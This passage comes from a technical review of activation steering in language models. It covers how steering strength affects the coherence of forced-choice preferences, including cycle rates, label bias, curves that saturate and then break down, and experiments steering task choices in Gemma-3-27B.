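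Balancing the two orders also makes the surviving ranking much easier to detect. With random orders, the experimenter must compare x with y about 5,200 times to have a 95% chance that x wins the majority. If exactly half the comparisons use each order, about 260 are enough, because the effects of the label cancel. Even so, with ten comparisons per order, x and y would tie 79% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues would interpret such ties as indifference. In unsteered models, they found that the preferred letter was consistent across uncertain comparisons, with GPT-4o leaning towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly towards "B". A small additive bias would also produce this pattern, since it decides only the pairs whose utilities differ by less than b. At b = 0.5, no pair in the example would have a majority for "A" in both orders, because the smallest gap is 1. At b = 3, every pair would,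 although the utilities are still 2, 1 and 0. If "always A" answers spread to more pairs, the utilities may therefore be moving closer together, or the bias may be growing while the utilities stay the same.

Keeping the two orders separate helps distinguish these explanations. Researchers in psychophysics face the same problem when an observer must report which of two time intervals contained a faint signal. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* describes how a bias towards one interval gives each interval its own performance curve and inflates apparent performance in the favoured one. In the example, applying Φ⁻¹ to x's win rates over y in the two orders gives 4 and −2. Their average is the utility gap, 1, and half their difference is the bias, 3.

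This calculation needs precise probabilities. A win rate of 0.99997 would usually show up as 1 in a sample of ordinary size, and a rate of 1 corresponds to an infinite difference. Reading the probabilities the model assigns to "A" and "B" avoids this problem, if they are available.

### Always choosing the same option

A strong push could also make the model always choose z, regardless of the alternative or z's label. The three options then can't form a cycle, because z beats both of the others. We can't tell from the absence of cycles whether the model still prefers x to y.

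In the orderly shift, x beats y at a rate of 0.841 however large g becomes, but steering could also make the choice between them random. The average log loss measures how well the utility model fits in each case. It is the mean of −log P over the choices made, where P is the probability that the fitted model gave to each choice. Lower values mean a better fit, and the loss would be 0.69 if every choice were random. At the starting point, it is 0.33. If z always wins and the choice between x and y is random, it falls to 0.23, because two of the three comparisons have become perfectly predictable. By this measure the utility model fits better, even though the preference for x over y has disappeared.

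Accuracy on single choices, by contrast, falls from 89% to 83%, because the fitted model does no better than chance between x and y. If steering reliably reversed the choice between x and y instead of randomising it, accuracy would be 100% and there would still be no cycles, even though the two options that the vector was not meant to affect would have changed places.

The loss is easier to see with more options. If z wins every comparison and the model chooses at random in all the others, the cycle rate is (1/4)(1 − 3/n), which is 17.5% with ten options. Cycles stay rare only if the set is small or most of the comparisons involve the steered option. Measuring only how often z beats the other options would give no evidence about how the model ranks the rest.

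Because z never loses, its fitted utility has no finite value. Chawla and colleagues met a similar problem in human data on moral dilemmas, where 60 types of person split into groups of 54 and six, and one group never lost to the other. They drew their test items from the larger group. A steering study could likewise drop the steered option and fit the rest of the ranking separately.

### A push that depends on the opponent

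In the last case, steering helps z against x by an amount c but has no effect on z against y. The differences inside Φ become 1 for x over y, 1 for y over z, and 2 − c for x over z. If each option had one utility and all variances were equal, the difference between x and z would have to be the sum of the other two, which is 2, so the model cannot fit these differences for any c above zero.

Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, divide a set of differences into a ranking part and a circular part, much like the gradient and curl of the Hodge decomposition. They work with numerical comparison scores, but the same algebra applies to the differences inside Φ. Listing the pairs as x over y, y over z and x over z, the split is

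(1, 1, 2 − c) = (1 − c/3) · (1, 1, 2) + (c/3) · (1, 1, −1)

As c grows, the ranking part shrinks and the circular part grows. Singh and Davidov's conditions imply that strong stochastic transitivity fails once c exceeds 1 and weak stochastic transitivity once c exceeds 2. At c = 3 the ranking part is gone, and each option beats the next around the circle at a rate of 0.841. The cycle rate in single choices is 13.3% at c = 1, 36.7% at c = 2 and 60% at c = 3.

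A Thurstonian model with unequal variances can match all three rates as long as c stays below 1, so a good fit can hide the early part of this change. Beyond that, the model cannot match all three. The standard deviation of the difference between x and z is never larger than the sum of the standard deviations of the two neighbouring differences, so if both neighbouring pairs have a value of 1 inside Φ, the value for x over z must be at least 1 as well.

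Repeating the questions distinguishes a true cycle from noise. When each pair is asked 11 times and the majority answer is used, the cycle rate at c = 3 rises from 60% to 99%, whereas in the noise example it falls from 15.6% to 1.1%. Agreement between runs is not enough to show that preferences are coherent, since a model with a fixed cycle gives the same contradictory answers every time. Pokharel and colleagues make a similar point with a hypothetical method that always returns the same final ranking even though the underlying comparisons contain cycles.

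Song and colleagues tested for a rule that makes an option's appeal depend on the option it is compared with. In one of their gamble sets, the options run in small steps from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed that people choose the larger prize when the chances of winning are nearly equal, but the likelier win when the chances differ noticeably. Someone following this rule would prefer the first gamble to the second and the second to the third, but the third to the first.

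Across 20 models and 6,000 triples, Song and colleagues found 330 cycles, 222 of them in the direction that Tversky's rule predicts. These results do not prove that the models follow the rule, but a steering vector that changed the threshold below which a model ignores differences in the odds could create or remove such cycles without changing any gamble's utility.

In a large set of options, the share of cyclic triples cannot go much above 25%, even when the preferences are strongly circular. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya describe three equal groups that beat each other like rock, paper and scissors, while members of the same group are evenly matched. As the groups grow, the share of cyclic triples approaches 25%, the same as for coin tossing, although every choice between groups is certain. A steered model with a cycle rate of 25% may therefore be choosing at random or following a rigid circular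 rule.

Cycle counts can also miss smaller departures from a utility model. In simulations reported by *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026), the classic test based on cycle counts had limited power because it examines one triple at a time. A test that pooled information from all the comparisons detected the misfit much more often.

### Comparing the measures

The table below uses strengths at which three changes produce the same cycle rate. The orderly shift uses g = 1.5, noise halves the utilities, and the opponent-dependent push uses c = 1.13. The label bias is b = 3, with orders chosen at random. Under fixed content, z always wins, and x and y are equally likely to win against each other. Accuracy and log loss measure how well an equal-variance Thurstonian model, fitted to unlimited data, predicts new single choices. Order consistency is the chance that the language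 model picks the same option when it sees a pair once in each order.

Accuracy is the same for fixed content and the opponent-dependent push, and log loss is better under fixed content than at the starting point. Order consistency reveals the label bias but is slightly higher under fixed content than before steering. The rank correlation covers only x and y, the options that steering does not target, so it is either +1 or −1, and it is undefined when they tie.

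The orderly shift and noise match in every column, but the rate at which x beats y stays at 0.84 under the shift and falls to 0.69 under noise. A steering study therefore needs the choice rates for untargeted pairs as well as their order. Accuracy calculated from majority winners would be even less informative than the figures shown, because with enough repetitions, balanced across both presentation orders, it would reach 100% at the starting point and under the orderly shift, noise and the label bias.

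Small differences in cycle rates also call for caution. A set of 500 options contains 20.7 million triples, but the triples overlap, so they are not independent observations. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya show that when the options are sampled from a larger population, the error in the cycle rate generally shrinks only with the square root of the number of options. Using the same options at every steering strength removes some of this uncertainty from the comparison.

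| Change | Cycles | Accuracy | Log loss | Order consistency | Rank correlation, x and y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4.1% | 89% | 0.33 | 81% | +1 |
| Orderly shift | 15.6% | 74% | 0.56 | 63% | +1 |
| Noise | 15.6% | 74% | 0.56 | 63% | +1 |
| Label bias | 24.8% | 53% | 0.69 | 7% | +1, but close to a tie |
| Fixed content | 0% | 83% | 0.23 | 83% | None (tie) |
| Opponent-dependent push | 15.6% | 83% | 0.49 | 72% | +1 |

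## How choice odds change with strength: linear response, levelling off and breakdown

In the worked example's orderly shift, steering added an amount g to one option's utility. How g grows with steering strength has to be measured. Studies that test many strengths find that the odds of a choice change steadily at first and then level off, and that under very strong steering the answer stops depending on the question. None of these studies tested a full ranking, so we can only infer what their curves imply for preference coherence.

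The curves are simplest on the log-odds scale, where 0 is an even chance. A fixed change in log-odds moves a probability much more near 0.5 than near 0 or 1.

### The linear range

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would make various statements. The statements came in five sets of 1,000, each built around a persona such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. The researchers steered the model with a difference-of-means vector for the persona, at 33 strengths between −10 and 10, 21 of them between −1 and 1. They also varied the prompt by placing up to 128 example answers in the persona's style before the question.

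Their model treats steering and examples as two ways of changing how strongly the language model leans towards the persona. The log-odds of an answer that matches the persona are

c + a·m + e(N)

where c is the starting point, a is the effect of one unit of steering strength m, and e(N) is the evidence from N examples, which grows more slowly than N. With only four fitted numbers, this formula predicted the average probabilities at held-out strengths very well, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlations were similar for Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and the larger Llama-3.1-70B.

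The effect on log-odds was roughly linear for strengths between −1 and 1 and tapered off outside that range. Stronger steering kept moving the answers in the same direction up to a strength of about 3 for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, but only up to about 1.5 for the two nihilistic personas. In some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

Beyond this range the formula failed. The share of answers matching the persona moved towards one half, even after a long run of examples. Bigelow and colleagues describe this as chance performance, but a model that always said "Yes" would also match the persona half the time, because the matching answer was "Yes" for half the statements in each set and "No" for the other half. Separate figures for the two halves would show whether strong steering produced random answers or a fixed one.

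The formula fits averages over many questions better than individual answers. An average can rise in a straight line even if some questions respond quickly and others hardly at all. This difference matters for a ranking because whether a cycle forms depends on how three particular comparisons respond.

### Levelling off

Xu and colleagues proposed a curve that covers the whole range of strengths. They steered Gemma-2-9B at layer 20 and Qwen-2.5-7B at layer 14, using questions about psychopathy, questions about power-seeking, and ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. They steered by adding vectors, by changing some of the models' weights directly, and by training small add-on weight matrices (LoRA). All three methods gave curves of similar shape.

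For each question, they took two prepared answers, one expressing the concept and one expressing its opposite, and computed the probability of each under steering, without having the model write anything. They call the difference between the two log-probabilities the preference log-odds. As strength increased, the log-odds typically passed through three regions: a linear region, a transitional region where the slope changed, and a convergence region where the curve flattened.

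Their second measure, output validity (their "utility"), is the log-odds that the model writes one of the two prepared answers rather than anything else. Validity usually peaked near zero strength, fell as steering grew stronger in either direction, and then stabilised. This measure is rough for open-ended text, because a model that wrote an equally good review in different words would score lower. It suits forced choice better, because there the combined probability of "A" and "B" is the share of replies that follow the instructions.

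Xu and colleagues explain both curves by supposing that a model's activations normally stay within a limited region, and that the later layers handle activations outside it less reliably. For positive strengths, their decay factor is

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₊)²/L)^(−p)

where m₊ is the strength at which the steered activation passes closest to the normal region, L sets how far it can go before reliability drops, and p sets how fast the drop continues. Negative strengths have their own three constants. The preference log-odds are then

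(αm + β)·D(m) + b

where β reflects the preference before steering, α is the effect of the vector, and b is an offset that does not decay. Near m₊, D is close to 1 and the formula is a straight line. The validity curve has the same form without the αm term, but with its own decay factor. The two factors need not match, so a drop in validity does not show how much the preference signal has decayed.

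For steering vectors, the formula explained 93% to 99% of the variance in the preference log-odds (an R² of 0.93 to 0.99), and at least 97% for validity. These figures are less impressive than they look because the preference curve has nine adjustable constants, or eight if its two halves must meet at zero, and a curve that flexible can follow almost any smooth bend. A harder test is to fit the constants on one set of questions and predict another. On this test, the R² for preference fell to between 0.65 and 0.80 for steering vectors on the AxBench concepts. For a difference-of-means vector on Gemma's psychopathy questions, it was −0.14, which is worse than predicting the average at every strength. Xu and colleagues conclude that the curves generalise well overall, but their results support the general shape more than any particular set of constants.

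Under the formula, a flat region can also be a peak, a plateau or a stretch of slow growth, depending on p. At large strengths D shrinks in proportion to m^(−2p), so the steering term αm·D(m) changes in proportion to m^(1−2p). If p is above one half, the steering term eventually fades and the log-odds return to b. If p is exactly one half, the term levels off, and if p is lower, it keeps growing slowly. For example, with α = 1, β = 0, m₊ = 0 and L = 4, a p of 1 gives a steering term that peaks at 1.0 when m is 2 and drops to 0.2 when m is 20. A p of one half gives 1.4 and 1.99 at the same strengths, approaching a limit of 2.

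### What this curve would mean for a ranking

Xu and colleagues compared pairs of opposite answers and did not test rankings. But suppose their curve also held for forced choices. Let option i have utility uᵢ before steering and a sensitivity aᵢ to the vector. If option i carries the label "A" and option j the label "B", the log-odds of answering "A" would be

D(m)·[(uᵢ − uⱼ) + m(aᵢ − aⱼ)] + b

When b = 0, the term in brackets is the difference between uᵢ + m·aᵢ and uⱼ + m·aⱼ, so each option still has a single utility at every strength. D is positive, so it cannot change which option is chosen more often. Majority choices therefore stay transitive at any steering strength, and if D is the same for every pair, strong stochastic transitivity also holds.

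Steering can change the ranking of options. Options i and j swap places at m = (uᵢ − uⱼ)/(aⱼ − aᵢ), and each pair can swap only once. At high strengths, the ranking approaches the order of the options' sensitivities, so steering can replace the original ranking with a different one that is also transitive. As D shrinks, every choice moves closer to 50–50.

The table shows both effects for three options, x, y and z, with utilities of 2, 1 and 0. Only z responds to the vector, with a sensitivity of 1, and D(m) = 1/(1 + m²/16). The numbers are invented. The starting cycle rate is higher than in the earlier example because the same utilities now pass through a logistic curve.

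| Strength m | D(m) | Ranking | x over y | z over x | Cycles in single choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | x, y, z | 0.73 | 0.12 | 12.7% |
| 1.5 | 0.88 | x, z, y | 0.71 | 0.39 | 21.7% |
| 4 | 0.50 | z, x, y | 0.62 | 0.73 | 16.6% |
| 8 | 0.20 | z, x, y | 0.55 | 0.77 | 16.7% |
| 20 | 0.04 | z, x, y | 0.51 | 0.67 | 22.1% |
| 40 | 0.01 | z, x, y | 0.50 | 0.59 | 24.1% |

Raising the strength from 4 to 8 makes the model choose z over x slightly more often and barely changes the cycle rate, but it cuts the remaining margin of the preference for x over y by more than half. An experimenter who measured only how often the model chose z would pick a strength near 8 and miss this drop. At a strength of 20, the model still prefers x to y, but an experimenter would have to ask about 7,300 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the model choose x in the majority of trials.

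The offset b favours the label "A" whatever the options are. When D has shrunk almost to zero, b largely determines the choices, and a b of 1 makes the model answer "A" 73% of the time for every pair. Averaged over the two presentation orders, each option is then chosen about half the time, just as if the model were choosing at random. Bigelow and colleagues' results at high strengths have the same ambiguity.

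An offset could also depend on the options. If each option had a constant cᵢ that did not decay, the choices would settle into a ranking by those constants, and a large constant for z would make the model always choose z. Offsets that favour x over y, y over z and z over x would be more damaging. If each were worth 0.2 in log-odds, the larger utility differences in the table would outweigh them at low strengths, but from a strength of about 79 those differences would have decayed enough for the majority choices to form a cycle. Strong steering could then reveal an inconsistency that was already present.

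### Assumptions that could fail

The conclusion that majority choices stay transitive depends most on the assumption that the push is a difference between two sensitivities. The opponent-dependent push in the worked example does not have this form, so it can produce true cycles.

D might also decay unevenly across pairs. A positive multiplier cannot reverse a majority, so the order of preferences would stay the same, but strong stochastic transitivity might fail. If x, y and z have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and D is 1 for x against y and for y against z, the model picks x over y and y over z at rates of 0.73. If D were 0.3 for x against z, the model would pick x over z at a rate of only 0.65, below the 0.73 that strong stochastic transitivity requires.

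A difference in effective strength is more serious. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found in a theoretical analysis that the strength at which a word's probability peaks depends on the prompt. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) treats the shift in the curve's position between two settings as something to estimate, since theory describes the curve for one context at a time. In the example, z overtakes y at a strength of 1 and x at a strength of 2. A cycle would therefore need an effective strength above 2 when z is compared with x but below 1 when z is compared with y. It takes a fairly large difference in effective strength to produce a cycle when the options' utilities are widely spaced, but a smaller one can be enough when they are similar.

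The offset b may also change with strength, because steering vectors often favour one label. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) argues that this is inevitable in two-way classification when most of a model's errors fall in one class, because a vector that contrasts successes with failures then also contrasts the two labels. The study tests for this by checking whether a vector still works under a different rule, where simply favouring one label would not help.

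*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a direction that appeared to track truthfulness. Steering one way along it made the model more truthful when the correct answer was 1 and less truthful when it was 0, and steering the other way did the reverse. A growing bias towards one answer would produce this pattern, and in a forced-choice experiment that bias would act like the label bias in the worked example.

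### Why very strong steering erases the question

Taimeskhanov and colleagues offer a mathematical account of the breakdown. They begin with a simplified model in which each concept is a separate set of words and the network has learned its training data perfectly. In this model, the score of each possible next word changes at its own constant rate as steering strength increases. A word with an intermediate rate gains probability and then loses it as words with higher rates overtake it. Words outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than words within it.

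The same mathematics implies that the log-odds between any two words keep changing linearly with steering strength, even as both words become improbable. A vector for joy could make words like "happiness" so much more probable than "A" and "B" that few replies were valid, while the log-odds between the two letters kept changing at the same rate. In the simplified model, this change is the same for every prompt, so steering would only bias answers towards one letter, whatever options the letters stood for. Steering can change preferences between options only if later layers combine the vector with the prompt's description of those options, and the simplified model has no such layers.

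Taimeskhanov and colleagues separately prove that, in real transformers, steering every token with ever-increasing strength makes the next-word scores approach values that depend only on the steering vector. This happens because a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before it scores the next word. If the steering vector is much larger than everything else in the stream, it makes up almost all of the rescaled stream. In the limit, the model gives the same probabilities of "A" and "B" for every pair of options, in both orders. This is the fixed offset b in the formula for rankings.

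Simple geometry suggests how the approach to this limit might look. Suppose the added vector is at right angles to the original activation and s times as long. Rescaling then multiplies the original part by 1/√(1 + s²), which is D(m) with p = 1/2, L = 1 and m₊ = 0. This factor is 0.998 at s = 0.06 (the highest strength that Gilg and colleagues show), 0.71 at s = 1 and 0.32 at s = 3. Under weak steering, rescaling alone would therefore barely affect the original preferences. The layers in between may react at much lower strengths, so this is only a lower bound on the disturbance.

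The theory also describes the cost of weak steering. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measure it by cross-entropy, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. For small strengths in their simplified model, the increase is

½ · V · m²

where V is the average variance, across prompts, of the rates at which the words' scores change. The cost has no linear term, so halving the strength cuts it to a quarter, while the effect on log-odds falls only by half. If preferences respond in the same way, weak steering buys a change in utilities at a low price in general performance.

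They checked these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to models with 8 billion. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy was U-shaped around zero steering strength and flattened at large strengths. The share of responses that expressed the target concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, with some exceptions. In one case, the share for "evil" rose early, dipped and rose again because the language model judging the text counted words like "cold" and "sad" as evil. A stricter judging prompt removed most of the early rise, which shows that an apparent change in the response to steering can come from the measurement.

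### Trait expression that rises and then falls

Studies that score generated text often find that the effect of steering rises and then falls as strength increases, whereas Xu and colleagues found that it levelled off. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, deception, writing styles and imitations of public figures. They added difference-of-means vectors at layer 15 with multipliers from 1 to 20, and had GPT-4.1 score each response for the trait, coherence and relevance. For most behaviours, the trait score rose at low multipliers, peaked, and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell steadily and approached zero at the highest multipliers. A minority of behaviours, mostly formatting and style, benefited from stronger steering.

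This decline need not mean that the model's leaning towards the trait weakened, because a judge can find a trait only in a readable response. Suppose that, as steering gets stronger, the share of valid responses that show a trait rises from 50% to 80% and then to 90%, while the share of responses that are valid falls from 98% to 90% and then to 40%. The share of all responses that are valid and show the trait then rises from 49% to 72% before falling to 36%. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by computing the probabilities of prepared answers. A forced-choice study can avoid it by reporting the odds of "A" against "B" separately from the share of replies that are neither.

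Bas and Novak also found that the highest useful steering strength depends on how many examples a vector is built from. For a vegan persona, the trait score peaked at a low multiplier when the vector came from few examples, but kept improving at higher multipliers when it came from more. The distance between the positive and negative examples did not predict how well steering worked across the 50 behaviours (r = −0.045). An experimenter therefore cannot choose a safe strength from the vector's length and has to test a range.

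Validity can fall quite suddenly. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a study of models' tendency to agree with users, at least 88% of responses were valid in every category of question up to a strength of 2, but fewer than 68% were at a strength of 4. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that strong enough steering made Claude Opus 4.1 answer yes-or-no questions incoherently, with neither "yes" nor "no". At lower strengths, the steering vectors did not make "yes" more common on unrelated questions, so a bias towards one answer does not always come before the breakdown.

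Published curves do not always show this breakdown. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) omits degraded conditions from its sycophancy curves, including some at the largest strengths tested on a Qwen model.

### Comparing directions at an equal side effect

In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, the top-performing vectors on a Gemma model worked best at a strength of 2,000, while some conditions on Qwen broke down at 500. To avoid such mismatches, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales strength by the activation's length, much as Gilg and colleagues do. It states that a given strength then means the same thing in every layer and model.

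Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used the same scaling but found that a fraction of 0.1 disturbed Gemma-3-12B about 100 times as much as it disturbed Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3.5-9B. To make comparisons fair, they matched the size of the disturbance instead of the size of the vector. They measured the disturbance on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, K, between the model's next-word predictions with and without steering. K is zero if steering doesn't change these predictions.

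The experimenter steers with each direction at several strengths and records K and the effect on the target behaviour each time. The budget is the value of K for a reference direction at a modest strength, and the experimenter estimates every direction's effect at that value. Since K grows roughly with the square of the strength, Sadeghi and Becker interpolate between measured points using the square root of K. Suppose a direction has an effect of 0.2 at K = 0.0004 and 0.6 at K = 0.0036, and the budget is 0.0016. The square roots are 0.02, 0.06 and 0.04, so the budget lies halfway between the two points and the estimated effect is 0.4.

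They used this method to compare directions that detect a concept well with directions that change behaviour well. They started with the difference of means and adjusted it to varying degrees for the spread of activations within each class, which made it a much better detector. For truthfulness, however, the direction near the best detector moved the model's answers only 21% to 64% as much as the unadjusted difference of means at the same K. For sentiment, a partly adjusted direction steered 27% to 56% better than the difference of means, but most of this advantage disappeared in two of the three models when the texts used for detection matched those used for steering.

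These results affect which vector to choose in preference experiments. Gilg and colleagues chose their probe direction for prediction, so steering with it may take more strength than necessary. If so, another direction might shift the same utilities while disrupting the rest of the ranking less. Testing this would require refitting the utilities and counting the cycles for each direction at the same K.

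*CBMAS* (2026) already collects part of the data needed to fit a ranking at each steering strength. It steps through a range of strengths, forces a choice between answers labelled "A" and "B", and records the odds, the Kullback–Leibler divergence and how well the model predicts text. It also repeats the test with a random vector and one at right angles to the steering vector, which shows how much of the effect any vector of that size would cause. Extending the test to many options, in both orders, would produce the remaining choices needed for the ranking.

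An equal budget would not guarantee equal disruption of the choices. Sadeghi and Becker kept K between about 0.001 and 0.003, far below the values at their highest strengths, so their comparisons cover mild steering, not breakdown. They also note that K on neutral text may not reflect disruption of a particular task. A vector that favoured the letter "A" only after a list of options would barely change predictions on Wikipedia sentences, but could decide every close comparison in a preference experiment.

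## Steering task choices in Gemma-3-27B

Gilg and colleagues come closest to testing whether preferences stay coherent as steering strength increases. They learned a steering vector from fitted utilities, applied it at several strengths, and recorded forced choices between two tasks. In Gemma-3-27B, their main model, steering almost completely controlled which task the model chose. They did not refit the utilities under steering, so it is still unclear whether the steered choices form a ranking.

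### From task choices to a steering vector

The 6,000 tasks, each a single user prompt, came from five public collections: real conversations with ChatGPT, everyday instructions, competition mathematics, requests that models tend to refuse, and prompts in which two values conflict. Gilg and colleagues had Gemma choose between pairs of tasks, fitted a utility to each task, and kept 1,000 tasks for testing.

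They trained the probe on prompts that each contained one task rather than a choice between two, using the activation at the token that closes the user's message. On held-out tasks, its predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at r = 0.867. The correlation was still 0.834 when they left one of 14 topics out of the training data and tested on that topic, so the probe had learned more than which topics Gemma prefers.

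The utilities summarise the choices imperfectly. An earlier forum report on the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, used a pool of 10,000 tasks. Utilities from repeated runs correlated with the original ones at 0.94, but a perfect prediction of the utilities would have matched only about 87% of the pairwise choices. Utilities refitted under steering would have to be compared with a baseline like this one, because some misfit exists without steering.

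The steering vector also depends on the task pool. When Gilg and colleagues dropped the everyday instructions and repeated the procedure, the utilities of the remaining tasks barely changed (r = 0.931), but the new probe direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.705 with the old one. Experimenters using different task pools could therefore steer with quite different vectors even if their fitted utilities were nearly the same.

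### Pushing one task up and the other down

In the main experiment, Gilg and colleagues added the vector at layer 23 to every token of one task and subtracted it from every token of the other. They did not steer the rest of the prompt or the reply. The strength c is again a fraction of the mean activation norm. They tested 150 pairs, balanced between harmful and benign tasks.

Gemma chose the steered task about 1% of the time at c = −0.06 and about 99% of the time at c = +0.06. These rates describe the same result, because the intervention pushes one task down and the other up, so steering away from task A is the same as steering toward task B. The effect was about as large when one task was harmful and the other benign, even though the unsteered model usually has a clear preference between such tasks. A random vector of the same length had no effect on the rate.

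We can estimate how large a change in utility this would require. Suppose the original utility gaps between paired tasks follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, in units where the noise in each comparison has a standard deviation of 1. If steering adds g to every gap, the average choice rate is

Φ(g / √(1 + s²))

A rate of 0.99 requires a g of 2.33 if all the tasks start out equal, and 5.2 if s is 2. In the second case, a steered task that trailed its rival by two units would still win 99.9% of the time. At the top of the range, the steered choice therefore contains almost no information about the model's original preferences. Intermediate strengths, at which these preferences still influence the outcome, would be more useful for studying a ranking.

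The same vector worked when a prompt gave Gemma a different persona. Averaged over six personas, the rate moved from about 0.05 to 0.95, although Gilg and colleagues had fitted the vector only to the default assistant's choices. They could also make an "evil" persona choose helpful tasks, which counts against the idea that the vector only makes the model follow its persona prompt more closely. Gilg and colleagues do not rule out that the vector changes a task's salience, meaning how much it stands out in the prompt as the thing to work on.

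### Where in the model the push works

The vector controlled choices only when applied at certain layers. In a sweep at a strength of 0.05, the effect rose sharply from layer 17, peaked at layer 23 and collapsed above layer 35. The probe predicted utilities best at layer 32, nine layers after the steering effect peaked.

The change of layer probably explains most of the difference from the earlier results, although the two tests differed in too many ways to measure the contribution of each difference. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, steering with a vector from layer 31 shifted the probability of choosing a task by only about 17%, with the largest effect at a strength of 0.03. The newer test used a different layer and achieved near-total control, at strengths that differed only by a factor of two. The earlier test used 300 borderline pairs, for which the unsteered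 rate lay between 0.2 and 0.8. These rates pooled both presentation orders, so some pairs may have looked borderline only because Gemma always picked the first task. Steering on the content of a task has to overcome that position bias before it can change the answer.

A transplant experiment gives some idea of what happens after layer 23. Gilg and colleagues showed Gemma the same two tasks in both orders and copied the activation at the end-of-turn token, which closes the user's message, from one run into the other. If this token carries the choice, the second run should switch to the other task. Copying the activation at all layers reversed the choice in 56.9% of 9,611 cases. With copying at a single layer, the reversal rate was near zero up to layer 24, above one half from layer 28 to layer 34, and near zero again at layer 35.

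These results suggest that the model evaluates each task at that task's tokens, then records a choice at the end of the message, and reads that record when it begins to answer. Steering at layer 23 would act on the first step. Gilg and colleagues call the evidence for this account tentative.

The record seems to contain a position as well as a preferred task. In a smaller set of transplants, the reversal rate was about 84% when both prompts contained the same tasks. It dropped to about 31% when the second prompt contained two unrelated tasks, where only a signal such as "take the second one" could carry over. Renaming the tasks from A and B to 1 and 2 left the rate at about 75%, so the signal does not depend much on the letters. A vector acting on the end-of-turn token could therefore bias choices towards one position, which would distort a ranking in the same way as the label bias in the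 worked example. Adding the vector to the tasks' own tokens is a safer way to change preferences between them, provided each task appears in both positions.

### Pushing a single task

Gilg and colleagues also steered only one of the two tasks. Across the six personas, this shifted choices about half as much as steering both. When the default assistant chose between two benign tasks, strong enough negative steering made Gemma avoid the steered task completely, but positive steering made Gemma choose it only slightly more often.

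A constant shift in utility cannot produce this pattern. Let the steered task lead its rival by d before steering. Each task in a pair takes a turn as the steered one, so for every lead of d there is another of −d. If a push of +c adds g to the utility and a push of −c subtracts g, the average rates must satisfy

P(+c) = 1 − P(−c)

A drop to almost zero in one direction would have to come with a rise to almost one in the other, but it did not.

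Gilg and colleagues suggest that upward steering saturates because Gemma already values most benign tasks highly. High utilities alone would not cause saturation, because utilities in a Thurstonian model have no upper limit and only the differences between them matter. The limit would have to come from how Gemma turns activations into utilities. Suppose no task can have a utility above 2, and two benign tasks both have a utility of 1.8. Steering could then raise one task's utility by at most 0.2, so Gemma would choose it over the other at a rate of Φ(0.2), or 0.58. Lowering its utility by 3 would reduce that rate to Φ(−3), or 0.001.

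Results from the evil persona fit this explanation. That persona ranks benign tasks much lower, and steering was considerably less limited in pushing them up. Averaged over all pair types, single-task steering moved the evil persona's choice rate from 0.257 to 0.719, a range nearly symmetric around 0.5.

Saturation is compatible with a utility function at every strength, but the function would not change by a fixed amount per unit of c. Upward steering would hardly raise tasks near the top but could raise lower tasks a lot. If an experimenter pushed every task up equally, differences between the model's favourite tasks would disappear first. In the previous section's log-odds model, each option's sensitivity stayed constant as strength increased. Here the sensitivity seems to depend on the direction of the push and the task's starting utility.

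In the invented example, pushing one task up and the other down would change the gap by 3.2, of which the upward push contributes only 0.2. Much of the near-perfect control over pairs of benign tasks may therefore come from making the other task less attractive, so the two-sided result is not evidence that the vector could move a chosen task to the top of a ranking.

### The range of usable strengths

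Gilg and colleagues added the upper limit of 0.06 after inspecting the results of their main test, and they describe the range as exploratory. They had chosen layer 23 using 50 pairs at strengths up to 0.05, then ran the main test on 150 pairs from the same pool of test tasks. Two of the 150 pairs had already appeared in the first set, and 38 contained at least one task from it. These choices are unlikely to account for an effect of this size, which a random vector did not produce at all, but they could somewhat exaggerate the effect at the endpoint.

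A later sweep tested steering strengths up to 0.10, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each response was coherent as text. About 90% of responses still passed at 0.10. Gilg and colleagues also applied the vector at layer 25 to every token, using open-ended prompts. In that test, at most 4% of responses were incoherent at strengths up to 0.05, but 11% were incoherent at 0.07 and 97% at 0.10.

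The choice of tokens is a plausible explanation, but it may not be the whole one, because the two experiments also used different prompts and layers. Steering every token directly changes the activations of each word the model writes, and later words build on those changes. When only the task descriptions are steered, the vector affects the reply only indirectly, through what later tokens take from those descriptions. The theorem that very strong steering erases the question also assumes that the vector is added everywhere. A decay factor fitted to one method would therefore be a poor guide to the other, even with the same model and units.

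A response can pass a coherence check without following the question's instructions. In the open-ended tests, Gilg and colleagues asked Gemma to rate its willingness to do something from 1 to 10. It answered 0 at a steering strength of −0.05 and 12 at +0.05. Both answers are easy to read and fit the direction of steering, but they fall outside the scale.

The choice rates also exclude trials in which the model made no choice. If a tenth of the trials were excluded, a rate of 0.99 would mean that the model chose the steered task in 89% of all trials, and its preference in the excluded tenth would be unknown. In the main experiment, refusals stayed near their unsteered level, so the exclusion cannot explain the swing in choice rates.

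### Why control of choices is not a new ranking

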